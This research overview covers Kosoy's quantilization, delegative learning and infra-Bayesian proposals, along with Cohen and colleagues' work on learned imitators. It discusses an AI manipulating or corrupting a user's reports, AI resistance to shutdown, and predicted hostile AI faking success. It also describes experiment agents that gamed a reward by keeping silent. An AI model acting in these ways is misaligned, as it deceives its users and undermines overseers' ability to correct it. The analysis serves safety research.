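An AI that quantilized over the whole task could do serious damage in this situation. Suppose 20% of the user's possible paths end in real success, 50% in failure without corruption, and 30% in corruption, after which she reports even more confidence than she would after a real success. With q = 30%, the AI would choose only corrupted paths and reduce her chance of success from 20% to zero.

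This is why the manoeuvres are short and the user reports a timeline instead of a single probability. Someone who expects to fail eventually may still be confident that they won't fail in the next hour. In Byrnes's corrected version, the 99% is the user's chance of not failing within the hour, and the hazard is a round of Russian roulette that the AI might misjudge as safe. As before, drawing five samples raises the risk from 1% to at most 5%.

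The protocol still needs a well-calibrated user, as a reader pointed out in the discussion of *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*. Kosoy accepted this and explained that she starts with whatever simplifying assumptions she needs, as long as some of the core difficulty remains, and relaxes them later. Her earlier work on delegative reinforcement learning assumed that the user never falls into a trap, a mistake that nobody can undo. In this protocol, the user may fall into one but has to know roughly how likely that is.

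That can be hard when the probabilities are so small. If the user in the table reports a risk of 0.1% and the truth is 1%, the manoeuvre with q = 5% could lose 20 points instead of 2, and success could fall from 20% to 10%. It takes a lot of experience to discover such a mistake. A thousand independent hours without a failure would show only, with 95% confidence, that the hourly risk was below about 0.3%.

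### What happens when the AI repeats this?

In September 2021 Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, argued that a sufficiently clever AI could get what it wanted anyway. Suppose the AI places enormous value on turning off the stars until the universe is colder, and people find this frightening. A ban on frightening actions would lead the AI to look for a way to do it without frightening anyone. Quantilizing might not help, because people would have misjudged many of the actions that both they and the AI rated highly.

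Kosoy replied that if the user's chance of deciding to turn off the stars is much smaller than q, the quantilizer's chance is small too. But Steiner had in mind a long series of ordinary-looking steps, each chosen because it led towards turning off the stars. He linked this to the weaker guarantee that quantilizers have when they act repeatedly and the increases in likelihood multiply.

Kosoy answered that each of her AI's manoeuvres aims only to raise the user's evaluation when that manoeuvre ends. The AI doesn't set a long-term goal and then look for small steps towards it. Steiner conceded that he had misunderstood, and that his story made no sense for an AI that only tries to raise the user's reported estimates. He added that this "puts a lot of weight on these estimates".

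Repetition does much less damage here because the corruption risks add up instead of multiplying. If ε is 0.01% for each manoeuvre and q is 0.1, each manoeuvre carries a risk of at most 0.1%, and ten carry at most 1%. The user working alone for the same ten periods would run a risk of about 0.1%, so the total risk rises at most tenfold.

However, ε has to stay at 0.01% in each new situation the AI creates. If one manoeuvre puts the user in a situation with a 1% short-term risk, the next one at q = 0.1 could corrupt the user 10% of the time. The AI should then use a larger q or stop intervening, though the 1% risk would remain even under full delegation. The AI is supposed to learn of the change from the user's new report, but this works only if the user is still uncorrupted and notices the danger.

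Even when ε stays low, the limit on total corruption reaches 100% after a thousand manoeuvres, so it no longer guarantees that corruption is rare. But if every manoeuvre meets the condition above, each one raises the expected true chance of success, however many came before it. The user is then still better off than working alone, even on a long project.

### Can the user judge what the AI finds?

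Steiner also doubted that people can recognize the best actions. Chess programs beat people partly by playing moves that people consider bad. A program that played only moves people approve of might still beat everyone, but people could be wrong about why those moves were good. Steiner thought this might be true of a large share of the moves that both people and the program rated highly.

Kosoy's answer starts by defining rational action as maximizing expected utility according to one's own beliefs. A person can have good reason to trust a more capable agent if it has information that the person lacks. Someone who knows that a chess move came from an exhaustive search of the game can be sure it is good without understanding why. Kosoy says that formalizing this requires infra-Bayesianism, her theory of agents that plan for the worst case among a set of probability distributions. Steiner accepted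 this as a better model of trust than one in which people are good at judging options and merely bad at finding them, but he wouldn't want an AI to use it to infer his values.

The chess example also shows a gap in the condition for a helpful manoeuvre, which assumed that uncorrupted reports are accurate. Suppose the user honestly overrates the prospects by 1 percentage point on average. By the same reasoning as for corruption, selecting the top 5% could raise this error to 20 points, enough to cancel a reported gain of 10. Ordinary misjudgement is surely much more common than hacking or manipulation, so it may limit the protocol more in practice. An ideal reasoner, who gave all their evidence its proper weight, would not have this problem.

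Shimi worried about the opposite limitation, that an AI sampling from the user's policy can take only actions the user might take. Kosoy called this "the price of safety", and added that how likely an action is matters more than whether it is possible at all. A person could conceivably type out a proof far beyond their ability, but a quantilizer will almost never pick something so improbable.

Repetition makes up for some of this. If the AI makes ten manoeuvres in a row, each chosen from the best tenth of what the user might do, it can reach a result that the user alone would reach about once in ten billion attempts. In chess, Kosoy expects the AI to keep finding positions that the user considers good but would need luck to reach. It should play well above the user's level but below that of an unrestricted program. She concedes that such an AI might not be competitive with an unaligned one,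 though it might be good enough. Her later overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), describes another hypothetical protocol, Physicalist Superimitation, designed to learn the user's values and act on them.

### Would it let people correct it?

An AI is corrigible if it doesn't resist when its designers try to modify it. Kosoy argues that designers want to modify an AI because they made mistakes in building it, but those mistakes could just as well have ruined its corrigibility. She concludes that corrigibility makes sense only once the designers say which parts of the system they assume to be sound.

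A Hippocratic AI's information about its user's policy and preferences can be reliable but incomplete, which gives the user a reason to upgrade the AI later. Kosoy argues that the AI would not resist, because the Hippocratic principle rules out resistance unless the AI is highly confident that resisting is harmless. Being harmless on average isn't enough, since gains in one possible universe can't offset losses in another. If the information is reliable and the upgrade is beneficial, the AI can't become that confident. In the timeline protocol, a plan to resist would also have to stay close to what the user might do and end with the user reporting good prospects, which Kosoy considers quite unlikely.

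The principle resembles non-obstruction, which requires that switching an AI on not leave people less able to get what they want, for any of a range of goals they might have. Kosoy describes her version as continuous non-obstruction because at every moment it compares leaving the AI on with switching it off. The principle must also hold for every set of values and beliefs the user could plausibly have, given what the AI knows.

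Byrnes found this kind of argument suspiciously easy. Whenever he considers a design that might reach human-level ability, making it provably corrigible looks very hard, whereas in this argument corrigibility is a by-product of performing well. Kosoy compared the argument to cryptography, where a proof can cover every possible attack without listing them, provided that its mathematical assumptions hold. She said that reaching such proofs for advanced AI would also take a lot of hard work.

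Byrnes has a more specific doubt about the part of the system that makes the predictions. He agrees that the protocol looks safe if the AI accurately predicts what the user will do and how the user will later judge it. But to foresee where a researcher's half-formed idea will lead, the AI may have to come up with the idea itself. He expects this to require a system that pursues goals while it learns, and such a system might try to seize control of its own off-switch before it has learned to predict well. Kosoy agreed that this kind of learning involves choosing what to think about. She said she was already trying to formalize it and that it didn't invalidate her approach.

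## What can be guaranteed when the baseline and the world must be learned?

The guarantees for quantilal policies assume that the agent knows the baseline and exactly how the world responds to its actions. A real agent has to learn both, and some mistakes would leave it unable to use what it learned.

### Traps and the advisor

Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) illustrates the problem with two environments. In the first, an agent earns 1 point per step as long as it takes action a, but if it ever takes action b, it earns nothing from then on. The second is identical except that a and b are swapped. Before its first move the agent can't tell which environment it is in, so in at least one of them it chooses wrongly with probability one half or more. It therefore loses about 500 points on average over 1,000 steps, and about 500,000 over a million. This loss, called regret, grows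 in proportion to the length of the run, so no useful bound on it is possible.

Researchers usually avoid this problem by assuming that the environment has no traps, or by dividing the agent's life into episodes. With episodes, either the world resets after each one, or regret is measured from whatever state the earlier episodes left behind. An agent can then ruin its prospects in the first episode and still score well. Kosoy points out that algorithms with good regret bounds of this kind for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. That is unacceptable for an agent that controls a spacecraft or performs surgery.

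In her alternative, the agent can either act or delegate the step to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. The advisor must meet two conditions in every state:

- It never takes an action that lowers the best reward still attainable in the long run, so it never enters a trap.
- It takes some action that is optimal in the long run with a probability greater than p, which can be small.

The agent starts with N hypotheses, one of which must be correct. Each describes both how the world works and how the advisor behaves. The agent then proceeds as follows:

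1. It draws a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current beliefs, and works out the best policy if that hypothesis is true.
2. Before each action, it checks that every hypothesis it still considers gives the advisor some chance of taking that action.
3. If the action passes, the agent takes it. If not, it delegates.
4. It updates its beliefs, drops hypotheses that have become very improbable, and draws again after a fixed number of steps.

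Any action that the advisor might take is safe, so the check keeps the agent out of traps as long as it hasn't dropped the correct hypothesis. The agent typically delegates when the advisor has more than a p chance of taking the planned action under the drawn hypothesis and no chance under another, so watching the advisor also helps the agent learn which hypothesis is wrong.

Kosoy proves that, when the discount factor λ is close enough to 1, the average regret per step is at most a constant times (1 − λ)^(1/4). If we treat 1/(1 − λ) as the agent's time horizon, making the horizon 10,000 times as long cuts this bound to a tenth, while the number of delegations grows only about tenfold. The agent therefore eventually takes nearly all actions itself, and it can far outperform an advisor who seldom acts optimally. The proof covers finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, and the bound grows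 slightly faster than N^1.5.

The check depends completely on the advisor never making an irreversible mistake, which is a strong assumption. Suppose a surgeon makes a particular fatal mistake once in 10,000 operations. If every hypothesis assigns that mistake some small probability, it passes the check, and an agent that wrongly judged it to be the best action could then make it in every operation.

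### The plan to add quantilization

Kosoy's 2018 post on quantilal policies included a plan to use the advisor as the baseline, with the agent learning the advisor's behaviour as it went along. Quantilization would then stop the agent from making the advisor's mistakes much more often than the advisor does. This would allow the advisor to fall into traps, as long as it did so rarely.

In return, the theorem would give a weaker guarantee. It would bound regret relative to some version of the quantilum value, the score that a quantilal policy guarantees, instead of the best policy's score. The bound would also include a term proportional to the rate at which the advisor falls into traps.

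Kosoy does not appear to have published a proof of this theorem. Her 2019 paper still assumes an advisor who never enters a trap. Timeline-driven learning, from 2021, allows for a fallible user, but it is a sketch without a regret bound.

A proof would probably have to deal with a conflict over the time horizon. The agent needs a long horizon to make up for the cost of learning, but the longer the horizon, the more likely even a careful advisor is to fall into a trap. As a rough illustration, suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, learning costs H^(−1/4) per step on average over a horizon of H steps, and the advisor falls into a trap once in 100 million steps:

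| Horizon H | Cost of learning | Cost of the advisor's traps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 0.032 | 0.01 | 0.042 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 1 | no guarantee |

The constants in the 2019 bound would considerably increase the loss from learning, so the advisor might have to be even more reliable than this.

### The dangerousness bound

A regret bound also gives no protection if all of the agent's hypotheses are wrong. Kosoy worried about an AI that tries to learn its user's beliefs but can't model them accurately. Such an AI might be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe but unable to tell that it shouldn't. In a Shortform comment written before she formulated the Hippocratic principle, she proposed a separate safety requirement for this case.

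The requirement compares two plans, one that follows the baseline until some observable event S and one that follows the learning AI until S. After S, both switch to the policy that is best according to the user's beliefs and preferences. The AI's "S-dangerousness" is the expected utility of the baseline plan minus that of the AI plan. It should be small or negative for every S, in every world that fits some basic assumptions, such as the baseline being fairly safe.

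Because of the switch at S, the AI's dangerousness includes the value of opportunities it destroys. Suppose a much better AI arrives after 10 years, with 40 years still to go. The baseline earns 1 unit a year until then and leaves enough resources for the best policy to earn 5 a year afterwards, for a total of 210. The learning AI earns 2 units a year but uses up resources, so the best policy can earn only 3 a year afterwards, for a total of 140. The learning AI's dangerousness is the difference, 70. Without the switch, the learning AI would have looked better than the baseline, earning 100 units over the 50 years against the baseline's 50.

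Kosoy also applies the bound to shutdown. When the baseline policy is to comply with shutdown and the user's stated beliefs endorse it, an AI that does irreversible harm to stay on has high dangerousness. So does an AI that resists harmlessly for a long time, because value is lost as long as it resists. A low bound on dangerousness therefore allows at most brief, harmless resistance.

This is stricter than the Hippocratic principle in one way, because the bound has to hold even in a world the AI considers improbable.

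Kosoy thought this might be achievable. An AI can get reliable information without the right prior by drawing questions from a fixed distribution and checking its predictions of the user's answers. Where it lacks such information, it can follow the baseline. But she also saw a possible obstacle. The AI can become confident about how the user would answer a question, but it can't rule out that some rebuttal would change the user's mind. If people need to hear both sides debated before they can judge well, the bound may not be achievable.

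### Hypotheses that leave things open

Infra-Bayesianism is a more general way to handle hypotheses that can't capture the whole world. An ordinary hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible event, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and allow any probability distribution that fits the description. The agent judges a policy by its expected result under the worst of these distributions.

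Agents need this kind of hypothesis when they share the world with others as complex as themselves. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who play a game and each try to learn the other's strategy from some class. A strategy that learns well against everything in the class may not belong to the class. If Alice uses one that doesn't, none of Bob's hypotheses matches her strategy.

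In the chess discussion, Kosoy invoked infra-Bayesianism to address a more specific problem: an AI may be able to consult a computer whose outputs the user can't predict, even probabilistically. A set of distributions can represent that uncertainty.

Infra-Bayesianism and quantilization have a similar structure. A quantilal policy is chosen for the worst hidden penalty whose average under the baseline stays within a fixed limit, and an infra-Bayesian agent's policy is chosen for the worst distribution its hypothesis allows. This similarity suggests the same tools might work for both, but it doesn't by itself prove the missing theorem.

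The recent results on learning with such hypotheses concern robust bandits. In each round, the agent picks an option, called an arm, and an adversary picks any distribution of outcomes that the true hypothesis allows for that arm. The benchmark is the highest average reward that any arm guarantees. If one arm gives an average reward between 0.6 and 0.9 and another between 0.5 and 1, the benchmark is 0.6 per round. An agent that averages 0.6 has no regret, even if the other arm would have averaged 1.

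Kosoy introduced this setting in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) and proved that, for a large class of problems, regret grows only as the square root of the number of rounds T. For the linear case, Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) tightened the bound to match the one for classical linear bandits, which is proportional to the number of dimensions.

A low-regret algorithm is of little practical use if it takes too long to run. Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time algorithm with regret of about √T, the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. It works when the set of arms and the set of outcomes are each a ball, the reward is linear, and unknown linear equations connect each arm to its possible average outcomes. They also prove that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so this case seems close to the limit of what is practical.

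In a simpler version of the algorithm, the agent plays each chosen arm for a block of n rounds to average out the noise. It keeps a region of average outcomes it considers possible, and enlarges the region whenever a block's average falls outside it. The agent picks the arm with the best worst case within the region, but if the region contains no outcome for some arm, it plays that arm first. The regret over T rounds is roughly n + T/√n, so the best block length is about T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, the regret over a million rounds would be about 10,000 points, compared with 1,000 for the full algorithm.

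Trying an unfamiliar arm is reasonable in a bandit problem because a bad round doesn't affect the next one, but it could be fatal in a world with traps. These bandit problems also have no baseline that the agent must stay close to, so the bounds don't carry over to quantilization. Kosoy and Pathak do mention a closely related idea, the smoothed adversary. Like a quantilizer, this opponent can't make any outcome more than a fixed number of times as likely as it is under some base distribution.

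### Is a learned imitation a safe baseline?

A quantilizer that learns its baseline by watching people uses its model of them as the baseline, not their actual behavior. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that even a very good model can be unsafe for this purpose. Training penalizes an imitator for giving too little probability to what people do, but it does much less to stop the imitator from giving some probability to things they would never do.

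Suppose a person never takes a certain harmful action, but the imitator gives it a 1% chance. The KL divergence of the imitator from the person is only 0.01 nats, which is excellent by the usual measure of imitation. Yet a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that uses the imitator as its baseline could take the harmful action every time, which would make its likelihood ratio relative to the person infinite.

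This also matters for timeline-driven learning, because the user's forecast limits how often the user causes corruption, but the AI samples from its prediction of the user. Any extra chance of corruption in that prediction is also multiplied by up to 1/q.

Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any hypothesis that has predicted people well, there is a second that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then predicts that people will do whatever scores highest on the agent's utility function. The second hypothesis fits all past data exactly as well as the first. If its program is Δ bits longer, the imitator must give it at least 2^−Δ of the first hypothesis's weight.

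Once the event happens, an agent can therefore follow a nearly optimal policy while its KL divergence from the imitator stays within about Δ bits, however safely the people behaved. More training data helps only because more of the simple events will already have happened, and the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

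The proof also implies that the policy is at most 2^Δ times likelier than under the imitator, so a quantilizer is exposed if q is small enough. For q = 0.01, however, the twist would have to fit into fewer than 7 bits, which is surely too few to describe an event and a utility function. Repetition weakens this protection, since a hundred manoeuvres at q = 0.1 could together use up to 332 bits. It would be harder to devote them all to a single plan, though, if each manoeuvre is chosen only to get a good report from the user.

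To look for this effect, Cohen and colleagues trained agents based on the language model Mixtral-8x7B to play a teacher talking to a student. The same model, without the extra training, wrote the student's lines. A separate program scored how positive the student's replies were, and the agents received that score as their reward. Each agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

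With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. Starting this pattern used most of the budget, and continuing it used very little. In longer conversations with the same budget, the agents were silent even more of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo, as the judge, preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat agents' in 88.7% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agents' in 84.7%.

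With a budget of 10 nats, the agent can always do something that the imitator would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent when a student says something like "I didn't want to bother you". The agents were probably exploiting a difference between the imitator and the people it imitates.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can push an imitator into simple, unhuman behaviour with a small KL budget. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that the best-scoring policies are simple in general, and a silent teacher is not a catastrophe. The budgets were also large by quantilization's standards. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can diverge from its baseline by at most 4.6 nats, which is less than half the smaller budget.

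### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues recommend a more cautious imitator, which Cohen developed earlier with Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda. It keeps a set of the most probable hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the set assigns to it. If one hypothesis puts two actions at 70% and 30%, and another puts them at 40% and 60%, the imitator gives them 40% and 30%. The remaining 30% is the probability that it asks the person for help.

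As long as the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never overestimates how likely the person is to take an action, so it gives no probability to actions the person would never take. A quantilizer that gives each action at most 1/q times the imitator's probability therefore also gives it at most 1/q times the person's true probability. Taylor's bound on hidden cost then holds again, apart from any cost of asking for help.

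The method resembles the check in delegative reinforcement learning, but it also accounts for how likely the advisor is to take an action. That makes it promising for proving the theorem Kosoy planned in 2018, though it doesn't provide a regret bound against the quantilum value. The imitator asks for help less and less often. The cubes of its probabilities of asking add up to a finite total, so the probability can be 10% or higher only finitely many times.

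The ideal version is impossible to compute, and Cohen and colleagues know of no practical approximation they would trust where a catastrophe is possible. It also requires the true description of the person to be among the hypotheses. In a 2021 discussion of the earlier version, Kosoy expected that infra-Bayesianism could remove this requirement, but she said only that she had some idea how.

### Predicting a user who thinks for longer

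Imitation alone can't do much better than the person it copies. One remedy is to predict what the person would conclude after much more thought. Another is to let the person work with the help of earlier imitations and then imitate the result. A critic of the cautious imitator objected that errors could build up over many such rounds. Kosoy replied that running many rounds was like imitating someone for longer, so the designer could compensate by making the learning more cautious, with limited downside.

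Kosoy was more concerned about hostile AI inside the predictions. If the system predicts what a user will write after years of work, some of the predicted futures may contain a hostile AI that has taken over and is writing in the user's place. An accurate prediction would then reproduce that AI's output in the present. The same can happen when the system has to imagine scenarios that never occur. Predicting many people working in parallel for a short time avoids the problem, but only if the task can be split up.

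Small risks per cycle add up quickly. In Kosoy's example of 1,000 cycles with a 0.1% risk each, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. The 37% she gave is the chance of no failures.

In March 2021 Kosoy also considered skewing predictions of the user towards success. This could work much like quantilization. If the user succeeds with probability s, predicting only the successful cases multiplies the probability of any event by at most 1/s. But the skew can also favour a hostile AI that fakes success. Suppose the user really succeeds in 1% of predicted futures, and a hostile AI fakes success in another 0.1%. The hostile AI would then account for about 9% of the apparent successes.

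Kosoy's later agenda seems to rely less on staying close to the user's behaviour. Pursuing the user's values directly, as in Physicalist Superimitation, could avoid the limits of quantilizing what a person might do, but it makes safety depend much more on getting those values right. Kosoy and Pathak present their 2026 algorithm as a small step towards aligning a superintelligence, and they stress the problem of learning efficiently when no hypothesis describes the world completely.
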